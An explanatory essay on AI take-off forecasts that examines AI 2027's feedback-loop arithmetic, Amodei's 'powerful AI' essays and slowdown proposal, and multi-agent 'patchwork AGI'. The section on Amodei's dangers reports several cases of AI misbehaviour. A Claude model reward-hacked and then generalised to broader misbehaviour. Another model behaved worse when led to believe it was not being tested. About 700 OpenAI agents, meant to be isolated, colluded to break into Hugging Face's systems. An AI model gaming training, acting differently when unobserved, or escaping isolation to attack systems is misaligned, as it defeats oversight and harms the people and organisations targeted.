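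The central estimates add up to about 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about 13 months in the median forecast and nine months in the story. The 80% intervals are very wide, running from 2.4 years to a million years of human research for the last step, and from June 2027 to after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They argue that there isn't enough evidence to avoid this. That seems true, but it means the precise multipliers in the table have little evidence behind them.

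### The arithmetic of the software feedback loop

A simpler model shows what has to be true for research to speed up in this way. Let software quality, S, be the amount of capability that a company gets from a given amount of computing power. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far. Suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r is then the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. In the software feedback loop, AI does the research, so the amount of research done each month is proportional to S.

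To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each successive doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as good and does twice as much of it per month. Dividing by two gives the factor by which the length of each doubling changes:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and every doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. Starting from a first doubling of six months, the model gives:

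| r | Length of the first four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | More than 500 years |

When r is 2, an endless series of doublings would take only about 20 months (6 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 20.5). Taken literally, this would mean infinitely good software before the end of the second year. That is impossible, so the loop must hit some limit first, and the practical question is how many doublings happen before then. AI 2027 gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster and the cost of training a given model halves perhaps five to ten times within weeks or months (ten halvings would cut it by a factor of about 1,000), then stops falling.

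Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 1.2 the loop accelerates, but ten doublings still take more than three years. They estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Those odds make a fast take-off a serious possibility, although the speed in AI 2027 is towards the upper end of these estimates.

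In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones need more work. One piece of his evidence is that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years took roughly 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

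r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Over those four decades, research effort grew about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was around 5, far above the threshold. A field can need steeply rising research effort and still support an accelerating loop.

Thorstad's doubt about how long the growth would last is harder to answer. The chip figures describe hardware, and software may not behave the same way. r could also start above 1 and fall below it once AI systems have found the easy improvements, so the loop would accelerate for a while and then slow down. AI 2027's scenario depends on r staying high long enough to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, though growth could slow after that.

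### Scarce computing power for experiments

The model also assumes that better AI researchers always get more research done. In practice they have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. If a company has a fixed number of chips and can't get more out of each one, even a million very capable researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

In the extreme case, the number of chips alone determines how much research gets done each month. Better AI then doesn't speed up research, so the division by two no longer applies, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. With r at 2, which would otherwise produce runaway growth, progress slows, and successive doublings take 6, 8.5 and 12 months.

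The truth is probably somewhere in between. More efficient software lets researchers run a given experiment on fewer chips, and researchers with better taste waste fewer experiments. But results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, and the most informative experiments may need the most chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland account for this bottleneck. They estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but algorithmic progress as a whole only five times faster. Suppose coding takes half of a 100-day project, and running and interpreting experiments takes the other half. Making coding 100 times faster cuts the project to 50.5 days, which nearly doubles the pace. To reach a fivefold speedup, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on further gains. For example, companies now divide their chips among many projects, partly so that one team can run experiments while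 another writes code. With coding this fast, companies could concentrate their chips on the most promising work.

The same bottleneck holds back Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only 50 times faster. That multiplier is uncertain because no one has observed a research organisation with so many researchers and so few chips for each. In a note on Agent-3's smaller multiplier of four, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it an "uncertain best guess", and Agent-4's is at least as uncertain. If the true figure were 5, a year of algorithmic progress would take Agent-4 about ten weeks instead of one, and the committee would have much longer to find out whether it could trust the system.

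### Evidence from AI doing AI research

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They note that AI companies are best placed to measure this, but that competition may discourage them from publishing the results. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

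This is a remarkable increase in six months, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a piece of work doesn't necessarily make it faster. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the pace would rise by only about a third (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). The lack of a doubling is also weak evidence against AI 2027, in which the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 only around January 2027. The rest of 2027 will be a harder test of the scenario, in which the multiplier then rises from 3 to 50 within nine months.

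Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, tested the quality of the research instead. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. When one case was run again with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases are a small sample, and both models have since had successors.

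Still, the results fit the order in which abilities develop in AI 2027. Agent-2 and Agent-3 master engineering while their research taste lags behind, because a company gets little feedback on whether a research direction was good, and gets it slowly, whereas a program passes or fails its tests within minutes. In the story this lag lasts about five months, as OpenBrain uses its superhuman coder to build training exercises in the missing skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that the gap is instead a scientific problem that would take human researchers about five years to solve. In that case the loop would run more slowly for a while, because AI would do nearly all the engineering but people would still have to choose the experiments.

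### Criticisms of the timeline model

Even if the loop works as described, it cannot start until AI can automate coding, and the forecast of when that will happen has attracted the most technical criticism. The simpler method in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* extends the trend METR measured in time horizons, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. In the scenario, the trend keeps accelerating, and by March 2027 AI has 80% reliability on tasks that would take a skilled person years.

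The main objection is that this acceleration makes the data on current systems hardly matter. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the model predicts an unlimited time horizon by that point, wherever it started. A system that starts with a horizon of one hour would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 27 months. One that starts at one minute would get there only six months later. If every doubling took four months, the gap would be two years.

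It is reasonable to expect that each doubling in task length will eventually take less time. Someone who can complete a one-year project probably needs few new skills to complete a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two might require a real advance. An AI that could always notice and correct its own mistakes would have no obvious maximum task length. But forecasters still have to assume when the doublings start to speed up and how quickly they do so. Those assumptions can move the date by years, and a few years of measurements can't settle them.

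A published graph seemed to show the model's predicted path next to METR's measurements, but Kokotajlo and colleagues later acknowledged that they had generated the curve incorrectly. In December 2025 they replaced it with a path that the model had actually produced. The forecast also assumed that neither governments nor AI companies would slow AI down. That assumption became less safe once OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

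Sarma and colleagues argue that influential models of take-off should face the kind of adversarial testing that climate models do. AI 2027 has had some testing of this kind, because its authors published their assumptions and code, invited criticism and changed the forecast in response. In May 2025 Lifland updated AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, lengthening his timeline and adding an analysis of how much the forecast depends on the accelerating trend. Further changes by July moved the median a year and a half later.

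At the end of the year, AI Futures Project replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding three to five years later. This is in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before it can do all the coding. A later start would probably also mean a slower take-off. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that if the superhuman coder takes longer to build than they expected, the later steps are likely to be harder too.

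## Amodei's account of millions of expert AIs

Most of AI 2027 takes place inside one AI company, but Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, is more interested in what very capable AI could do in laboratories, hospitals and factories. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) assumes that such AI will exist and describes the five to ten years after it arrives. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his definition of such AI and turns to its dangers.

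Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and burdened with hype, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He gives it six properties:

- Expertise: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- Tools: it has everything that a person working remotely has, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials and give people instructions.
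- Unsupervised work: it takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
- Body: it has none, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Number: the computers that trained it can run millions of instances, which can work separately or together.
- Speed: it takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when it has to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

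He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the later essay, he imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

This is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI set. A system more skilled than the most capable people in the world would belong at the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, which they call artificial superintelligence. Someone could therefore accept that AGI has arrived and still think Amodei's geniuses are a long way off.

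In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Models were already fast enough, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. GPT-6 Astra has since added the ability to use ordinary software and do research-level mathematics. But there is little reason to think AI can write extremely good novels, given Mowshowitz's complaint about the quality of its writing, or that it could safely be left alone for weeks like an employee, given Mollick's experiments.

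### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei rejects two simple answers to the question of what his geniuses would achieve. One is that they would solve everything within days. The other is that they would add very little, because data and social institutions already set the pace of progress. He borrows an idea from economics instead. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. In the same way, extra intelligence helps a project only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five things that could:

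- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same measurements.
- Inherent complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise buy only ten more days of accurate prediction.
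- Human institutions. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Most of these limits loosen with time. The geniuses might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, or help a government redesign its rules for clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects progress to be slow at first compared with the intelligence available, then to speed up as AI finds ways around each obstacle.

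He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. In 2024 he thought this would probably happen but would matter less than people imagined, because the other limits would still apply. AI 2027, by contrast, bases its whole scenario on this feedback loop.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's best-known prediction is that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job rather than just analysing data. It would also choose experiments, invent methods and tell people or laboratory robots what to do.

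The argument starts from the observation that a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as gene sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

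- The same few people often make several of them, which points to skill more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.
- Successful projects often began with little money or support.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

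These reasons are suggestive, but the first two can be read in other ways. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets better students and more money, which would help her make another even if the first was luck. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity only in hindsight. Nobody has counted the other curiosities in bacteria that looked equally promising and led nowhere, and AI biologists would have to test many of those too.

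To reach the top of Amodei's range, the tenfold speedup also has to apply to the ordinary work of biology, not only to the major discoveries. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). That gives 55 years' worth of progress in a decade, which is near the bottom of his range. He expects most of the ordinary work to follow from the major discoveries.

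He lists what a compressed century might bring: prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a human lifespan of about 150 years, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases. He presents the list as guesswork but supports parts of it with past trends. Cancer death rates, for instance, have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in 100 years (1 − 0.98^100), and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. So his phrase "most cancer" fits the trend, but his 95% figure exceeds it. The lifespan trend is weaker evidence, as he partly concedes, because much of the 20th century's gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

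### A drug programme that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug needs three years of design and seven years of clinical trials. AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the design stage to about 11 days, but the trials still take seven years, so the whole programme is only about 1.4 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another 11 days.

Amodei would say that this example leaves out how better thinking affects the trials themselves. Part of his answer is that better-designed drugs fail less often. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and a company tests its candidates one after another. It needs ten attempts on average, or 70 years of trials. If better design raises the success rate to one in two, it needs two attempts on average, or 14 years, even if each trial takes as long as before.

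The company could also test ten candidates at once. Even at the old success rate of 10%, it would have a 65% chance of at least one working drug after seven years (1 − 0.9^10). With hundreds of programmes running in parallel, medicine as a whole could advance very quickly even though each drug still took seven years.

But ten times as many trials need ten times as many patients unless each trial gets smaller, and Amodei has a good argument that many would. Trials are large partly because most new drugs barely work, and it takes many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

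Running trials side by side doesn't help when one treatment has to build on the results of another. In an ordinary century, ten-year programmes allow ten rounds of design and testing in sequence. With design at 100 times human speed, the number of rounds that fit into a single decade depends almost entirely on the trials:

| Length of trials | Length of one round | Complete rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|
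| 7 years | 7.03 years | 1 |
| 3 years | 3.03 years | 3 |
| 1 year | 1.03 years | 9 |

Amodei assumes a drug will take about one year from start to finish, so a decade would allow nearly as many successive rounds of drug development as a century used to. If each drug took seven years, a decade would allow only one round. For treatments that build on each other, his prediction therefore depends at least as much on shortening trials as on having millions of genius-level AIs.

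Amodei's precedent for a short trial is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. But a vaccine trial can be quick in a pandemic because many of the people who receive the placebo soon fall ill. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait much longer to see who develops it. Amodei acknowledges this problem for ageing in particular, and hopes for biological markers that would show within months whether a drug was slowing ageing. Researchers would still need at least one study lasting years to establish that a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life. He admits that AI might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone yet being able to tell.

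Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) praises the essay as unusually concrete but asks what it would take for any country to get the benefits on Amodei's timescale. The table suggests that part of the answer is for governments to start improving their clinical trial systems now, which they could do without waiting for powerful AI.

### AI discoveries of 2026

Mathematics is the most favourable test of Amodei's view, because mathematicians don't need cells, patients or particle accelerators. If progress in any field is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence, it should be in mathematics.

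Results from 2026 support this. In September OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow always stay smooth. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same model, as TNW reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

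Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), already calls the Navier–Stokes result a solution. But publication alone doesn't confirm a result, and checking can quickly become the bottleneck. An expert who needed two weeks to referee each of the 722 manuscripts would take nearly 28 years to finish. Lean removes most of that work when a formal proof exists, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians care about and decide which results are interesting.

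Biology offers a less clear case. On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people spent years gathering the evidence in the laboratory, and Claude was used once there was data to analyse. That would be close to the view Amodei set out to refute, that AI can interpret a biologist's data but can't produce more of it. One disputed case can't settle the matter. A better test of his prediction would be a major laboratory technique that AI had conceived and then developed by directing the experiments.

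### Robots and automated factories

Powerful AI has no body, so at first it would need people to carry out its experiments and build its equipment. Robots could take over some of that work. A laboratory robot can run 168 hours a week, while a technician works about 40. The gain is smaller when an experiment is slow because of the biology, since cells in an incubator already grow overnight.

Robots would matter more in manufacturing, where they could help to make more robots. In this "industrial explosion", a physical counterpart to the software feedback loop, AI would design robots and run the factories, the robots would build more factories and robots, and output could grow without more human workers. If a complex of automated factories could build a copy of itself in a year, one complex would become 1,024 after ten years. If copying took three years, there would be about ten after the same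 period.

The loop has to cover nearly every job, from mining ore to replacing a worn bearing. Amodei writes that automation has usually let people concentrate on the work machines can't do, so when machines do 90% of a job, the same workforce can produce ten times as much by doing the remaining 10%. If robots did only 90% of the work, the industrial explosion would stop after a tenfold increase, which is just over three doublings. After that, output could grow only as fast as people could be found for the remaining 10%, or as fast as robots learned to do it.

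Amodei expects much slower growth than yearly doubling. He suggests the economy might grow by 10 to 20% a year, which would double it every four to seven years. That would still be extraordinary, but much slower than the growth of the robot economy in AI 2027.

Amodei has become less confident that physical work will protect people's jobs. In 2024 he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time. By 2026 he thought this advantage might protect jobs for a while, but probably not for long, because machines already do a lot of manufacturing and will soon do much of the driving, and powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. But his examples are specialised machines. A self-driving car can't unload a lorry, for instance. An industrial explosion needs general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar objects and repair one another. These don't exist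 yet, and Amodei expects powerful AI to help invent them.

### The dangers Amodei names

Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when the country of geniuses appears. He says he would worry about five things: what the geniuses want, whether terrorists could use them, whether a government or company could use them to seize power, what they would do to the economy, and how such rapid change would affect people's lives.

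He takes a middle position on the first of these. He rejects both the view that AI can't turn on people because nobody trained it to and the argument that training inevitably makes AI seek power, which he considers too theoretical. He thinks models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from human writing, and that training selects among them in ways developers don't fully understand. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After cheating, it began to behave badly in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling it that cheating was allowed because it would help them understand the tasks.

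The simple remedy in this example is encouraging, but it is worrying that hardly anybody would have predicted either the problem or the remedy. Tests before release may not catch the next such problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a test model internally to make it believe it wasn't being tested, the model behaved worse.

Terrorism requires both a motive and an ability, and Amodei thinks the two rarely go together. Someone who could make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. A patient AI adviser could give that ability to someone who has only the motive. A single instance of the AI would be enough for such a person, so the danger doesn't depend on having 50 million geniuses. Anthropic blocks such requests with a separate monitoring system, which adds nearly 5% to the cost of running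 some models. A competitor could save that money by leaving the system out, which is one reason Amodei wants laws as well as voluntary safeguards.

A pathogen spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be tested in slow trials, manufactured and distributed. AI that designed both equally quickly would therefore favour the attacker, at least until governments had shortened the time needed to respond.

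Amodei worries even more about established powers. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom refuse orders. Autonomous drones and AI surveillance could replace them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democratic governments that turn such tools on their own citizens, and he includes AI companies such as his own. On the economy, he predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. His last category is the least definite and includes much longer lives, unhealthy attachment to AI, and the loss of a sense of purpose.

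### The proposal to slow the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would continue. He thought democracies could moderate their pace only slightly, by keeping advanced chips from China to gain a lead of a few years and using part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

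Amodei's demands grew during the year. In June he asked for compulsory testing by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, an effect he had played down in 2024. The second is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of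 them joined the attack. The damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for this, so it is best read as an informed worry.

The plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

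Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn how agents go wrong, but that researchers now have plenty to study in current models.

The measures announced so far fall well short of a year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such waits would take four to six generations of models to add up to a year. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

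On Amodei's own account, slowing down would postpone the cures he hopes for. The drug example suggests that faster trials could make up some of the delay. If trials take seven of the ten years, cutting them to five would save as much time as a two-year slowdown would add, and that reform doesn't require more capable AI.

Elon Musk endorsed the September essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, because AI can help build its successor inside a company without any public release.

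Some critics object to the proposal because of who is making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among the leading companies to limit progress could protect their lead. Outside evaluation would address part of this objection, but only if the law requires it and the companies can't dismiss the evaluators.

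In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds a tension in Anthropic's strategy. The company builds leading models partly so that rivals will copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz argues that staying in front also pushes those rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

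Governments may be the larger obstacle. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei wants to combine any slowdown with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He is asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit the pace of development.

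Other critics say that slowing down isn't enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would build superintelligence first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. His point about authoritarian states applies less to his own plan, because evaluators and common standards could begin in democratic countries alone, for as long as their lead lasted, whereas an American ban would protect people from superintelligence only if China stopped too.

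## General ability spread across many specialised agents

Amodei's country of geniuses consists of copies of one model, each able to do almost any intellectual job. Many narrower systems might achieve as much together, even if each could do only a few jobs. Similarly, a hospital's surgeons, pharmacists and laboratory staff together treat illnesses that none of them could treat alone. AGI would then be a property of the whole network rather than of any single system.

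### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals and rewrites itself. He started instead from the tasks people use AI for, such as translating a text or recognising a face. As developers automate more tasks, the range of services grows until it covers nearly everything people can do, including the development of new AI services. Drexler calls this end point "comprehensive AI services", and says "comprehensive" has the same meaning as "general" in AGI.

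He suggests picturing all possible tasks as a map on which similar tasks lie close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the map, and a request goes to the nearest tile. Software could already do such matching in 2019, finding the 100 closest entries among more than ten million within milliseconds. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service trains a new system to fill it. For example, the first request to translate from a rare dialect might take days, but later ones would be routine.

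Drexler gave several reasons for thinking that general ability need not sit in one agent. Organic chemistry and financial management have little in common, so different people can learn them at the same time, and a firm that needs both hires two people. A single system that did both jobs would still need both bodies of knowledge, and its users would find it harder to see which part was doing what. A product also does not have to improve itself. An online translator does not need the tools used for AI research, so developers can keep those tools elsewhere and leave the translator unchanged for long enough to test it. The feedback loop in AI 2027, in which AI speeds up research, could likewise run through many separate tools instead of a single agent like Agent-4.

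He also distinguishes broad knowledge from broad goals. The best possible translator would know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but its task would still be only to translate the text it was given. And if services could do everything that a general agent could, people would have little reason to build a general agent, which would be riskier. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that this implies AI services will surpass human abilities before any single general agent exists. Society could then use those services to defend itself against such an agent.

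*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post that followed several conversations with Drexler, calls his ideas important but doubts many of his conclusions. One reason for doubt is that people who want more money would like to hand the whole problem to an agent that looks for opportunities unsupervised, whereas with a set of services they would still have to decide what to ask for. Drexler describes open-ended money-making agents as a particularly difficult problem, and he expected somebody to build AGI unless others actively prevented it. His claim that such agents offer "no compelling value" is more convincing as a claim about what society needs than about what individuals will buy.

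Drexler wrote in 2019 that generality was "a challenge, not a default", and found it hard to imagine one system generalising across the whole range of human knowledge. Large language models have since gone a long way towards doing so. His framework still describes how companies sell AI, because they can offer a general model as a narrow translation service. But a translator built on a general model has many abilities that translation doesn't require, so limiting its task no longer limits what it could do if something went wrong.

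Something also has to decide which services to call and in what order. If one system makes those decisions throughout a long project, the arrangement may behave much like the single agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. He concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and he asks for more research on agent-like behaviour that might emerge when services interact.

### The patchwork hypothesis

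In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of AGI, which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Drexler hoped that developers would choose a structure of separate services partly because it was safer. Tomašev and colleagues worry that such a structure could form without anyone planning it, and that nobody would then test it the way a company tests a new model.

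Their economic argument is that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, costs too much for most tasks. Suppose a firm has 1,000 small tasks a day and a frontier model does each for $1. Specialists can do 900 of them for 5 cents each, and a router, a program that sends each task to a suitable model, costs one cent per task. The firm then pays $10 for routing, $45 for the specialists and $100 for the frontier model to do the rest, a total of $155 instead of $1,000.

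The saving depends on the firm catching mistakes. If the specialists get 5% of their tasks wrong and the firm notices, the frontier model can redo those 45 tasks for $45. If the firm doesn't notice, and each mistake costs it $20, the mistakes add $900 and erase the saving.

Companies also sell small general models, so a cheap model need not be narrow. Tomašev and colleagues reply that even if frontier models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. They add that a model's harness, the software that guides it through its work, can turn it into a specialist, because a harness designed for one kind of work may make the model worse at others. Two copies of the same model also have different abilities if one can read a bank's records and the other can operate a laboratory's instruments.

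### Four agents write a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a financial analysis. Agent A coordinates the work, Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures from documents and Agent D runs code.

A client asks whether a retailer's rising profit is likely to last. B finds two years of filings and a news story that the retailer made $2 million by selling a warehouse. C extracts the revenue and profit figures from the filings. Revenue rose from $100 million to $110 million, and profit rose from $8 million to $11 million. D calculates that profit grew by 37.5% and that the profit margin rose from 8% to 10%, which looks as if the business is being run better. A then identifies the warehouse sale as a one-off gain and has D recalculate without it. Profit now grows by only 12.5%, to $9 million, and the margin rises only to 8.2%. A tells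 the client that most of the improvement will not recur.

None of the four could have produced this answer alone. B had the story but couldn't calculate its effect, C never saw the story, and D had the numbers but didn't know what lay behind them. A couldn't find or process any of the information itself. The four could analyse the company only once A combined the results.

Much of the intelligence is in A, however, which had to recognise that a property sale distorts the trend in profit. One capable model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could make the same connection. The group in this example gains an ability by pooling skills and access. To be generally intelligent, it would have to do the same across most fields, including ones for which nobody had designed a coordinator.

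### When a network becomes general

Complementary skills are of little use if agents cannot find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think shared standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. Examples include the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate. While connecting a new agent to a firm's systems is slow and expensive, the network of agents stays sparse. If standards make connecting agents almost free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards around it.

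General ability might build up gradually, or it might appear suddenly when somebody introduces a coordinator that is much better at dividing up tasks. In the sudden case, the specialists themselves would not have changed, so testing each one would not detect the new ability. The network may not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills directly from one another. Some members could also be human. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

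A network of agents has no launch date, so Tomašev and colleagues propose several signs that general intelligence is emerging. The main one is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Others are a rising rate at which new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. The four agents above already meet the first half of the main test, so whether they pass depends mostly on how many fields are enough, which the paper leaves open.

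### When teams beat single agents

The hypothesis assumes that agents gain more from working together than they lose by coordinating. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total budget of reasoning steps, so a team couldn't win simply by doing more work.

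They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated one another, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the relative change for two of the kinds of team.

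| Test | Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
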